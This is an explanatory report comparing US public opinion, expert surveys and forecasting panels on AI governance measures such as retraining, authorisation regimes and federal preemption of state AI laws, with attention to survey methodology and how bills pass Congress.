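# Public and expert support for AI governance measures, and which measures become politically feasible

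## Public support, expert support and expected passage

AI governance measures are the laws, regulations and agreements that governments use to constrain how people develop and use AI. Pollsters ask the public which measures it wants, researchers ask experts similar questions, and forecasters estimate which measures will become law. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed the polling in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* and built a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. They found that support for regulating AI consistently outweighs opposition, and that people trust neither companies nor governments to regulate it well on their own. Congress has nonetheless enacted few of the measures that poll well, and experts often rank measures differently from the public.

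Public support is the share of a general-population or voter sample that favours a measure as worded in the question. Expert support is the share of a defined group of specialists that favours it, and the figure means little without knowing which specialists were asked. Both describe preferences, while expected passage is a prediction of what other people will do. It is the probability that forecasters, experts or betting markets give to a measure becoming law by a stated date.

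Public support, expert support and expected passage can differ widely for the same measure. Suppose a bill would make every large AI developer pay an outside firm for a yearly safety audit. In a poll of 1,000 adults, 700 favour the bill, so public support is 70%. In a survey of 100 AI specialists, 55 favour it, so expert support is 55%. When asked how likely Congress is to enact the bill by the end of next year, the same specialists give a median answer of 10%, which is the expected passage. These figures don't contradict each other. A specialist who wants the audits and one who opposes them may both answer 10% because both have seen a committee chair block three similar bills.

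Researchers can eventually check a forecast, unlike a preference, against what happens. If someone gives each of a hundred bills a 10% chance of passing, about ten should pass. Researchers use long records of such forecasts to identify superforecasters, people whose forecasts have been unusually accurate. A bill can have a 10% chance of passing by next December and a 40% chance within ten years, so an expected-passage figure is nearly useless without a date.

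Political feasibility loosely means that present institutions and coalitions could realistically enact a measure, and public opinion is one influence on it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that as AI enters mass politics, public preferences increasingly shape which options elected officials can credibly pursue. They asked citizens to judge hypothetical proposals and found that people generally put safety ahead of innovation, public oversight ahead of industry self-regulation, and international rules ahead of national ones. Current approaches are often out of step with those preferences, which suggests that public opinion has so far had only modest influence. One reason may be low salience, meaning that voters care little about an issue compared with others.

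### The measures

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. The federal law may replace state rules with a national standard, or it may only stop the states from acting. Many people would accept preemption with a national standard but reject it without one.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast companies develop frontier AI, and a pause is a temporary halt to that development. Under an authorisation regime, a developer needs government approval before it trains or releases certain models, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a new drug. A rule that only requires developers to test their models and report the results is not an authorisation regime, because the company still decides whether to release the model.

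Other proposals would affect AI indirectly. Some would put a moratorium on new data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Others are economic, such as taxes on AI companies or payments to workers who lose their jobs.

### How a bill becomes law in the United States

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, and it goes to a committee. Most bills go no further because the committee's chair never schedules a vote. A bill that gets out of committee needs time on the floor, which the majority party's leaders largely control, and then a simple majority in the House. Passing the Senate is harder because senators can keep a debate going indefinitely (the filibuster), and ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers have to pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds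 vote in each chamber. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not completed this process by then has to start again.

A veto point is a stage at which a person or body can stop a bill. A bill has to clear every one, so its chance of becoming law is the product of its chances at each stage, given that it cleared the earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster gives the audit bill a 40% chance of getting through committee and onto the floor, then a 70% chance of passing the House, a 40% chance of finding 60 votes in the Senate, and a 90% chance of being signed by the president. Its chance of becoming law is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 10%.

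Legislators can get round some of these obstacles by attaching an unrelated provision to a bill that Congress treats as must-pass, such as the annual defence authorisation bill or a bill that keeps the government funded. Colleagues who dislike the provision may still vote for the package, because voting it down would mean a fight over soldiers' pay or a government shutdown. If the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that negotiators will add the audit rule to the defence bill, and a 95% chance that the defence bill will then become law, expected passage rises to almost 30%, even though public and expert support hasn't changed. The House and Senate can also pass certain budget bills through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules limit reconciliation to provisions that affect spending or revenue, and most AI rules don't fit that requirement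 well.

State legislatures can act without Congress, and presidents can issue executive orders. Forecasters therefore have to specify what would count as a measure "passing", as well as when.

### Who counts as an expert

AI experts have no licence or register, so the organisers of each survey decide who counts as one. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work and where they fail. Staff at AI companies know what is coming next, but often own shares in the company. Policy researchers know the bills and statutes, but many entered the field because they were worried about AI. Economists are better placed to judge what a rule would cost, and officials know what an agency could enforce with its existing staff. Little of this knowledge helps predict whether a bill will get 60 votes in the Senate, and even a brilliant machine-learning researcher may well forecast Congress no better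 than an attentive newspaper reader.

The best evidence on how much the choice of experts matters comes from a paired survey by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, which put the same questions to American adults and AI experts in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. A survey that recruited mainly at universities and one that recruited mainly in industry could therefore find opposite majorities and both be accurate. The two groups of experts hardly differed in their confidence in the government.

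Gender made an even larger difference. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three-quarters of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women giving the same answers, it would have been about 50%.

Pew had too few respondents from government and nonprofits to report their views separately. This gap matters to anyone interested in legislation, because many policy researchers and nearly all officials work in those sectors.

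### Random samples and volunteers

Pew Research Center's adult respondents came from a probability sample, which means they were selected at random and nearly everyone in the population could be selected. Pew writes to randomly chosen households from a Postal Service address list and invites the adult with the next birthday to join a standing panel. For this survey it approached 5,961 panel members, and 5,410 answered, a response rate of 91%. The rate falls to 3% when Pew counts everyone who refused to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the adult population on gender, race, education, party and other characteristics.

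Pew had no existing list of experts to survey, so it compiled one from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, ranging from NeurIPS, a leading academic meeting on machine learning, to trade shows such as the AI and Big Data Expo. It found 8,377 people who might qualify and email addresses for 7,933 of them. Very few replied to the first invitations. Pew waited for the autumn term, rewrote the invitation and, after an experiment showed that payment increased responses, offered a $25 gift card. In total, 1,013 experts took part, about 13% of those on the mailing list.

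Pew Research Center could adjust for non-response in its survey of the public but not in its survey of AI experts, although the experts' response rate was higher (13 per cent against 3). Pew knows the characteristics of the adult population and can weight a sample to match them. Nobody knows the characteristics of AI experts as a whole, so Pew left their answers unweighted and treats them as representative only of the experts who replied. The published margins of error, 1.6 percentage points for adults and 3.1 for experts, cover only random sampling error. If experts with strong feelings about regulation were more likely to respond, the margin would not reflect it.

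Expert surveys are also rarely much better than this. Many have a few hundred respondents or fewer, and some recruit through the organisers' professional networks, where people tend to share the organisers' concerns.

### The baseline comparison

McClain and colleagues report that the public and AI experts hold very different views on what AI will do but similar views on whether the government should regulate it. The figures below come from the question-by-question results that Pew Research Center (2025) published with the study.

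| View | US adults (5,410) | AI experts (1,013) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| More worried that government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% |
| More worried that government will go too far | 21% | 28% |
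| Not sure which is the greater worry | 21% | 16% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Experts were 39 points more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on the country, but the two groups differed by only two points, within the margin of error, on the worry that regulation will fall short. In this sample, optimism about AI evidently did not turn experts as a group against regulating it. Experts were seven points more likely to fear overreach, partly because fewer of them were unsure. Among people who picked a side, 73% of adults and 67% of experts worried more about too little regulation than too much.

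These results do not show support for any particular measure, because Pew asked only whether people worry that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI. Someone with that worry might want one of privacy rules, labels on synthetic video or a halt to frontier training, and oppose the other two. Large majorities could share the worry with almost any level of support for preemption or an authorisation regime. Many people in both groups also doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively.

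Pairing the public and expert surveys makes the comparison useful, as a later poll shows. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a 2025 survey across all 50 states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic polling consortium. On a question about federal regulation very similar to Pew's, 41% of respondents expected it not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and about a third were unsure. Comparing that 41% with Pew's 56% of experts makes experts look much keener on regulation than the public. But different dates, samples and wording could each account for some of that gap, and only a survey that holds them roughly constant can isolate the difference between the groups.

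### Newer figures

The data on expert opinion are becoming dated. Stanford HAI still relies on Pew's 2024 survey of experts for attitudes to AI's effects on jobs, the economy and medicine, although it adds newer forecasts from Forecasting Research Institute panels, in which specialists generally expected faster AI progress than the public did. The Pew survey predates both the change of US administration and two years of rapid technical progress, so experts' views have probably changed since.

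The data on public opinion are much more recent. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, in which 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. In 2024 the figures were 17% and 35%, but that question asked about "the U.S.", so the change in wording may explain some of the rise in pessimism. In the 2026 survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. By June, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026). The concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since, even as the share of adults who use chatbots grew from a third in 2024 to about half.

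Demand for regulation has kept growing. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but a university survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, had a similar result, with 65% saying the government had done too little to regulate AI.

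Confidence in the regulator, by contrast, has fallen. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no faith in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, making Democrats the more doubtful party. The most likely reason is the change of president in January 2025. If so, many respondents are judging the administration in office, and polls about who should regulate AI will go out of date faster than polls about whether anyone should.

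## Surveys that ask both what should pass and what will pass

Pew's paired survey asked two groups the same question. To find out whether support for a measure differs from its expected passage, researchers need to ask the same people both whether it should become law and how likely it is to. If the two figures come from different people, a gap between them may only reflect differences between the groups.

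Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, built such a panel and asked it about six policies. Their main interest was in growth and employment, so all six are economic:

- retraining for unemployed people who leave jobs at high risk of automation
- a modernised system of unemployment insurance
- a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work
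- a job guarantee, under which the government offers a job to anyone who wants one
- a tax on compute, the processing power that AI systems run on
- a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure and pay for it with a 0.7% value-added tax

Participants estimated how each policy, on its own, would affect economic growth and labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one). They did this once based on their own view of how AI will develop and once assuming that it develops very fast. They also said whether they supported each policy. The study therefore links what people think a policy would achieve, whether they want it, and whether they expect it to pass, which most polls treat separately.

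### The panel

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy professionals from US think tanks and similar organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues usually merge the company staff and the policy professionals into one group of 52 "AI experts". This makes sense for GDP forecasts, but it is less useful for readers interested in legislation, because the policy professionals are the participants most likely to follow bills as part of their jobs.

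Specialists were hard to recruit. The organisers contacted 4,866 experts and offered $100 an hour for a survey that took eight hours on average, and 147 (about 3%) finished it. The organisers then removed 26 who did not fit the definition of their group. A much higher share of superforecasters took part (38 of the 54 invited), probably because the organisers already knew them.

The 69 economists who responded were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited, and only 35% were from North America. Only two came from the pool of famous names, which included Nobel laureates. Another 24 study AI, and 43 study growth and technological change. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and region to match the invitation list, and report that this barely changed the results. But reweighting can't correct for what economists in Europe may not know about how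 the US Senate works.

Karger and colleagues recruited the public sample from CloudResearch Connect, an online pool of paid survey takers. Unlike Pew, they did not sample the population at random or weight the answers, and they warn that the results describe the people recruited, not Americans in general.

### What each group supports

The groups disagree most over the job guarantee, which 57.1% of the public and 13.7% of economists support. More than two-thirds of every group support retraining. The table combines figures from Karger and colleagues with those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study for general readers. For basic income and the job guarantee, the "unsure" column is the share left after subtracting supporters and opponents.

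| Policy | Economists in favour | Economists unsure | Economists opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% | 8.3% | 19.9% | over two-thirds |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 24.4% | 38.2% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 29.5% | 56.8% | 57.1% |

The sample included only 69 economists, so their percentages could vary considerably by chance. If both groups were random samples and everyone answered, the 43-point gap on the job guarantee would have a margin of error of about ten points, so chance would be very unlikely to explain it. The 10.5-point gap on basic income would have a margin of about twelve points. Economists and the public may not disagree about basic income at all, so the two figures are not good evidence of a divide.

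The public and economists made similar forecasts about AI, which mostly rules out the explanation that the public wants bigger programmes because it expects a bigger upheaval. Karger and colleagues described three possible states of AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can complete nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it beats humans at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave a combined 61% to moderate or rapid progress, and the public gave 59%. For rapid progress alone, the public gave 18% and economists 14%. The two groups' median forecasts for annual GDP growth by 2030 were 2.4% and 2.5%.

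The economists and the public in this study expect much the same economy but favor different policies. This weakens the hope that better information about AI will bring expert and public opinion together. On economic policy, at least, they seem to disagree about the policies themselves. Economists may worry about what a job guarantee would cost, or doubt that the government could find useful work for millions of people, while other respondents may simply like the idea that everyone who wants a job can have one.

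### What the economists think the policies would do

The economists' favourite policy, retraining, would have a modest effect by their own estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AI progress is rapid, they expected retraining to add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in 2030 and one percentage point (about 2.76 million people) to labour force participation. In the same scenario they expected participation to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030, so retraining would offset less than a third of the drop.

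On modernised unemployment insurance, another of the six policies, Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive of wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a new job at a lower wage. The insurance was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US scheme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The study found that this insurance shortened spells of unemployment by about four months on average, raised participants' total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself.

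Expected effects on growth and employment don't fully explain which policies the economists support. Basic income was the only one of the six policies they expected to reduce participation substantially, by two points, or about 5.5 million people on the same arithmetic. Yet more of them opposed the job guarantee (56.8%) and the compute tax (45.9%) than opposed basic income (38.2%). The Manhattan Project for AI tied with retraining for the largest expected boost to growth. The economists must also be weighing things the survey did not ask them to forecast, such as poverty, cost or how easily a future government could end the programme.

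### What they think will happen

Seven in ten of the economists surveyed support retraining, as does the public, but the economists gave it a 10% chance of being implemented. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a group can support a policy without expecting it to pass. Retraining isn't an especially hard policy for Congress to pass, because as a spending programme it could in principle go through reconciliation.

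The 71.8% figure is a share of people and the 10% figure is the chance of an event, so the 62-point "gap" between them doesn't measure anything.

Comparing how the six policies rank by support and by probability makes more sense. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't allow this, because it gives a probability only for retraining. If economists put the other five below 10%, retraining would be both the policy they like best and the one they think most likely to pass. Support would then be a fair guide to which policy has the best prospects, even though they expected none of the six to pass. If they gave the Manhattan Project 25%, perhaps because governments find it easier to fund a race with China than a training scheme, support would be a poor guide even to the order of the policies' chances.

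Six policies would make a weak test in any case. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings, Spearman's rank correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's places on the two lists. It runs from 1 for identical lists to −1 for reversed ones. Suppose the lists agree except that first and second place are swapped, as are third and fourth, and fifth and sixth. Each d is then 1, the squares add up to 6, and ρ is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. That looks like strong agreement. But two random orderings of six items give a correlation at least that far from zero about 6% of the time. A convincing answer would take fifteen or twenty policies.

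### Whether the implementation forecasts are informative

A sceptic could argue that the 10% figure is uninformative because Congress creates few large programmes in any year. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI or retraining could answer "unlikely" to every such question and nearly always be right.

For short deadlines this objection is mostly correct. If a panel answered between October 2025 and February 2026, Congress would have had ten to fourteen months to act by the end of 2026, which is very little time for a new national programme. When the true chances are all close to zero, the order of the answers is mostly noise, because people round to 1%, 5% or 10%. Knowing the outcomes later doesn't help much either. Forecasting researchers often score a forecast by squaring its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If retraining fails to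 pass, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004, where lower is better. The second forecaster thought the policy five times less likely but scores less than a hundredth of a point better, so even six failed policies would not be enough to tell which forecaster understood Congress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary also gives no time period for the 10%. If it were the chance in a single year, and stayed the same every year, the policy would have a 41% chance of passing within five years (1 − 0.9⁵). If it were the chance over five years, the yearly chance would be about 2%. An advocate would probably think a 41% chance worth years of work, but might well give up at 2% a year.

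Still, a low forecast is informative. People who favour a policy often persuade themselves that it will pass, but these economists evidently did not, since 72% favoured retraining and the typical forecast was 10%. The forecast also shows that they weren't endorsing retraining because they thought Congress was about to pass it anyway. The questions would be more useful with a later date, such as 2035, and a version that assumes rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, the economists attribute roughly ten million lost jobs to AI by 2050, and losses on that scale could change what Congress is willing to fund.

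It would also help to see the superforecasters' answers beside the economists'. If both groups said 10%, the figure would deserve more confidence.

### A European panel

A study of 29 European experts in mid-2024 covered a wider range of AI policies. It used a Policy Delphi, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again. The aim is to bring out the main options and disagreements, and anonymity stops the most senior participant from deciding the outcome. The experts rated how desirable, probable and feasible the policy options were.

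The policies that the experts most wanted, such as more citizen participation in decisions about AI, were ones they considered less probable and less feasible. The researchers call this a "desirability-probability gap". It goes further than the retraining result because it concerns how the policies ranked against each other.

The finding is more believable because wishful thinking would have narrowed the gap by leading the experts to overestimate the chances that the policies they liked would pass.

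Selection can explain part of this gap. Governments tend to adopt policies that are both popular with experts and easy to carry out, and adopted policies are no longer listed as future options. The desirable policies left on the list therefore tend to be the difficult ones. A panel could find a similar gap in almost any field, from transport to pensions, so the gap doesn't show that AI governance is unusually dysfunctional.

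"Greater citizen participation" is also hard to check, since a government could hold one citizens' assembly and claim to have done it. The Delphi study had 29 participants and relied on ratings of that kind, so it is decent evidence that experts see a gap but poor evidence of how large the gap is. It also took place in Europe, where proposals become law quite differently than they do in Congress.

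### Forecasts of government restrictions

Neither retraining nor citizens' assemblies would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The best source of forecasts about preventing such a release is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The project is due to run for three years and also collects forecasts from superforecasters and the public. Because the same people answer each month, changes in the forecasts are more likely to reflect people changing their minds than differences in who was sampled.

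In LEAP's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the organisers asked experts and superforecasters when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and that the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

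This 50% forecast is much higher than the 10% for retraining, but the question is also much easier to satisfy, because any one of three governments acting would be enough. If each had the same chance and acted independently, a 50% chance that at least one acts would mean only about 21% for each (1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.5). In practice, they would probably respond to the same alarming model, which would raise the chance for each. The forecast is therefore compatible with a chance of about 21% to 50% for the United States if the three are equally likely to act, and an even lower one if Europe is more likely to act first.

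Congress would not have to pass anything either. It would be enough for an official to block a single launch using existing powers. An authorisation regime is a much bigger step, and it might never restrict anything if the regulator approved every model. The LEAP figure is therefore not a forecast that an authorisation regime will pass, though people may quote it as one.

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Most people would call that a government restricting an AI model, but it did not count under the survey's wording, because the question was about initial release and Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who had correctly predicted bold government action in mid-2026 would still have answered the question incorrectly.

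In their written explanations, forecasters who expected a restriction soon pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Forecasters who expected a longer wait thought that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

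Many of these experts seem to expect a government to step in before AI causes a disaster, contrary to the common view that governments will act only after one. They gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 and, if one does occur, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of a disaster by 2031. This estimate is crude, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person, but it is far below the 50% chance they gave for a restriction by 2030.

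### Preemption, slowdowns and authorisation

The Forecasting Research Institute's account of the ninth wave has no figures on whether the experts would welcome a restriction, and the six policies that Karger and colleagues studied do not include preemption, a slowdown or an authorisation regime. So neither project shows for those three measures what Karger and colleagues showed for retraining, and anyone comparing support with expected passage has to take the two figures from different people.

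A proper test would be easy to add to an existing panel. The organisers could describe one bill, for example a federal law that replaces state rules on frontier AI with mandatory safety tests, and ask each participant both whether it should pass and how likely it is to be law by the end of 2028. They could then check whether supporters think the bill is more likely to pass than opponents do. If supporters put the chance at 40% and opponents at 15%, at least one group must be badly wrong, and the panel's overall average would depend on how many supporters happened to join.

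The wording would need care, as an early wave of LEAP showed. The organisers asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, and the first version of their report presented it as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that these are different quantities. If every participant were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate", none of them would give "rapid" any chance of winning the vote. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's launch announcement, records that the organisers corrected the report. A survey on legislation could easily repeat the mistake by treating answers to "What share of experts will say in 2030 that Congress has regulated AI?" as the probability that Congress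 will have done so, when they are forecasts of expert opinion.

*AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* describes another project, which started from the risks of AI. Metaculus is a forecasting platform, and FLI is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The organisers asked specialists which developments would matter most in several scenarios for advanced AI. They then chose US government policies and agreements between AI companies that were relevant to roughly the top twenty developments, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster estimated the probabilities. Mixing the teams was sensible because few people understand both AI and legislatures. But the organisers chose policies for their relevance to a risk, so a policy's inclusion doesn't mean the specialists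 wanted it.

### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about who will have frontier AI in 2035 and how it will be governed. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (CFR, July 2026) that the experts disagreed about almost everything, but nearly all agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI and that AI companies are already gaining power relative to the public sector.

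The Council arranged the answers on a grid with four possible worlds, which *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, describes in more detail. Several hundred people who study international affairs couldn't agree on which of these four broad worlds we are heading for, which is a reason to be suspicious of a confident forecast about a particular treaty nine years from now.

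The Council's experts think governments are falling behind on AI, and the LEAP panel gives even odds that a major government blocks a release by 2030. Both could easily be right. A government that has fallen behind lacks the staff to test models or the rules for what happens when one fails, but it can still panic and block a launch.

Someone who says governments are "failing to keep pace" is both predicting what they will do and judging that it isn't enough, and the survey finding doesn't separate the two. An expert who wants strict licensing and one who only wants officials to understand the technology could both agree with the statement while expecting quite different laws.

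## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Members of Congress and the White House have been trying to override state AI laws since May 2025, but no version had become a statute by early December 2026. The surveys that collect the same specialists' views on both what should pass and what will pass have not covered preemption. The evidence comes instead from voter polls, a survey of congressional aides, published arguments and a very small betting market. Some of this evidence looks contradictory because people use "preemption" to refer to quite different laws.

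### Three versions of preemption

A bare moratorium stops states from regulating AI and sets no federal rules to replace theirs. Preemption paired with federal standards also takes power from the states, but Congress writes federal rules. Narrow preemption covers only the few topics the federal bill regulates, and states stay free to act on everything else.

Suppose a state has one law requiring chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users and another requiring frontier developers to publish their safety plans. A moratorium without exceptions would suspend both. A bill pairing preemption with federal standards would replace the safety-plan law with a federal rule and, depending on its wording, might also displace the chatbot law. Narrow preemption on frontier safety would displace only the safety-plan law.

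The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 did not include federal standards to replace them. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026, pairs preemption with standards. Its Section 121 would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still regulate deployment, meaning how people and businesses use a finished model, as the AI policy newsletter Transformer explains in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

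The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, is a narrow bill that would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), it would leave in place laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and the states' own purchasing rules.

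In November 2026 Trahan proposed rewriting the bill around what she calls "floor preemption", in which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. If the federal rule gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, a state could demand a report within 24 hours but couldn't allow a week. This is barely what most supporters of preemption mean by the term, because a company could still face fifty different deadlines. Someone would also have to decide which law is "more protective" when a state has stricter audit rules but looser reporting rules than the federal law.

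### What voters were asked

In November 2025 the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, and the pollster YouGov asked voters whether Congress should use a defence funding bill to stop states from making rules for AI. *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports that 57% opposed this, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. Harris voters opposed it by 70% to 14%. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure. That is a plurality, so the institute's headline claim of "majorities across parties" is wrong for Trump voters.

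The question presents the moratorium unfavorably. It mentions no federal rules that would replace the state ones, and it puts the provision in a military bill, which some people will dislike regardless of the provision's content. A question about "one national safety standard in place of fifty state laws" would probably have drawn more support. But the wording was fair to what Republican leaders were then considering, since they had no replacement rules to describe.

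The institute had found the same three-to-one margin against the moratorium in June 2025. It also cites a September 2025 poll in which voters preferred protecting children from chatbots to helping the AI industry by nine to one. That poll doesn't measure support for preemption, because respondents had to choose between two priorities and almost any other priority would get less support than child safety.

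A June 2026 poll of likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), offered more options. Sixteen percent wanted no state regulation of AI at all, half wanted states to be free to regulate it until federal rules exist, and 20% wanted them to keep that freedom permanently. Support for barring the states reached only 20% among Republicans. Both organisations want AI regulated, but both found that under a fifth of respondents would bar the states, despite asking very different questions.

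The half of voters in the middle matter most for what Congress could pass. The AI Policy Institute adds them to the 20% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of the June 2026 draft could just as fairly add them to the 16% and say that 66% accept federal control once federal rules exist. These voters reject a moratorium without federal rules and seem open to a bill that pairs preemption with federal rules, but they weren't told how strong those rules would be or whether states could go further. Some might accept a strong federal law in place of California's but reject a weak one.

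### Congressional aides

Aides draft the bills and advise the members who vote on them, so their opinions may matter more than those of most experts. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, the original report of a survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse, gives the following results:

| Who should regulate AI | Aides in favour |
|---|---|
| A reasonable combination of federal and state rules | 57% |
| The federal government only | 37% |
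| States only | 3% |
| The president, by executive order | 3% |

Republican and Democratic congressional aides favoured a federal-state hybrid at almost the same rate, 57.5% and 57%. Among Republican women, 77% favoured it. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (3 February 2026) presents the result as support for a decentralised approach.

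That reading goes too far, because a "reasonable combination" is easy to agree with and covers every serious bill since. The June draft would have the federal government regulate AI development and leave deployment to the states, and the FRONTIER Act would leave the states even more. An aide who worked on either could have chosen that answer. The survey does show that a bare moratorium had little appeal to the staff of either party, since even the 37% who wanted federal regulation alone wanted federal rules, which a moratorium does not provide.

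HillFaith doesn't say how many aides answered or when the survey took place. There are about 12,000 aides, and if only a few dozen replied, the 77% for Republican women would be close to meaningless. Another of HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports, on a different survey by the same pollster, gives a headline figure of 86% for government rather than industry regulation, described as the average of 77% among Republican aides and 96% among Democratic aides. A simple average is accurate only if the two groups are the same size. The 57% deserves some weight because it was the same in both parties, but it is a rough figure.

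### The arguments on each side

Lawyers, lobbyists and campaigners have published a great deal about preemption, but this isn't survey evidence. Op-eds show some of the views people hold and why, but counting them can't show what share of specialists agree, because the people who write them are those who care most about the issue or whose employers do.

President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce backed a moratorium on state AI laws in late 2025, which S&P Global (2025) describes as a way to prevent fragmented regulation. Supporters argue that a developer that releases a model online reaches every state at once and can't sensibly train a separate one for each. It will tend to build for the strictest state, so legislators in California or New York end up setting rules for people in Ohio, who didn't elect them. Fifty sets of paperwork would also be a bigger burden for a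 start-up than for Google. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue more mildly that uniform standards for audits and incident reports would avoid a patchwork of state rules.

Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, or about 28 per state. Most bills fail, however, and those take up little of a company's resources beyond its lobbyist's time. The burden of a patchwork of state laws depends mainly on how many enacted laws place conflicting duties on the same developer, and that number must be far smaller. Two states that both require a published safety plan create some duplicate work, but their laws conflict only if the required plans are incompatible.

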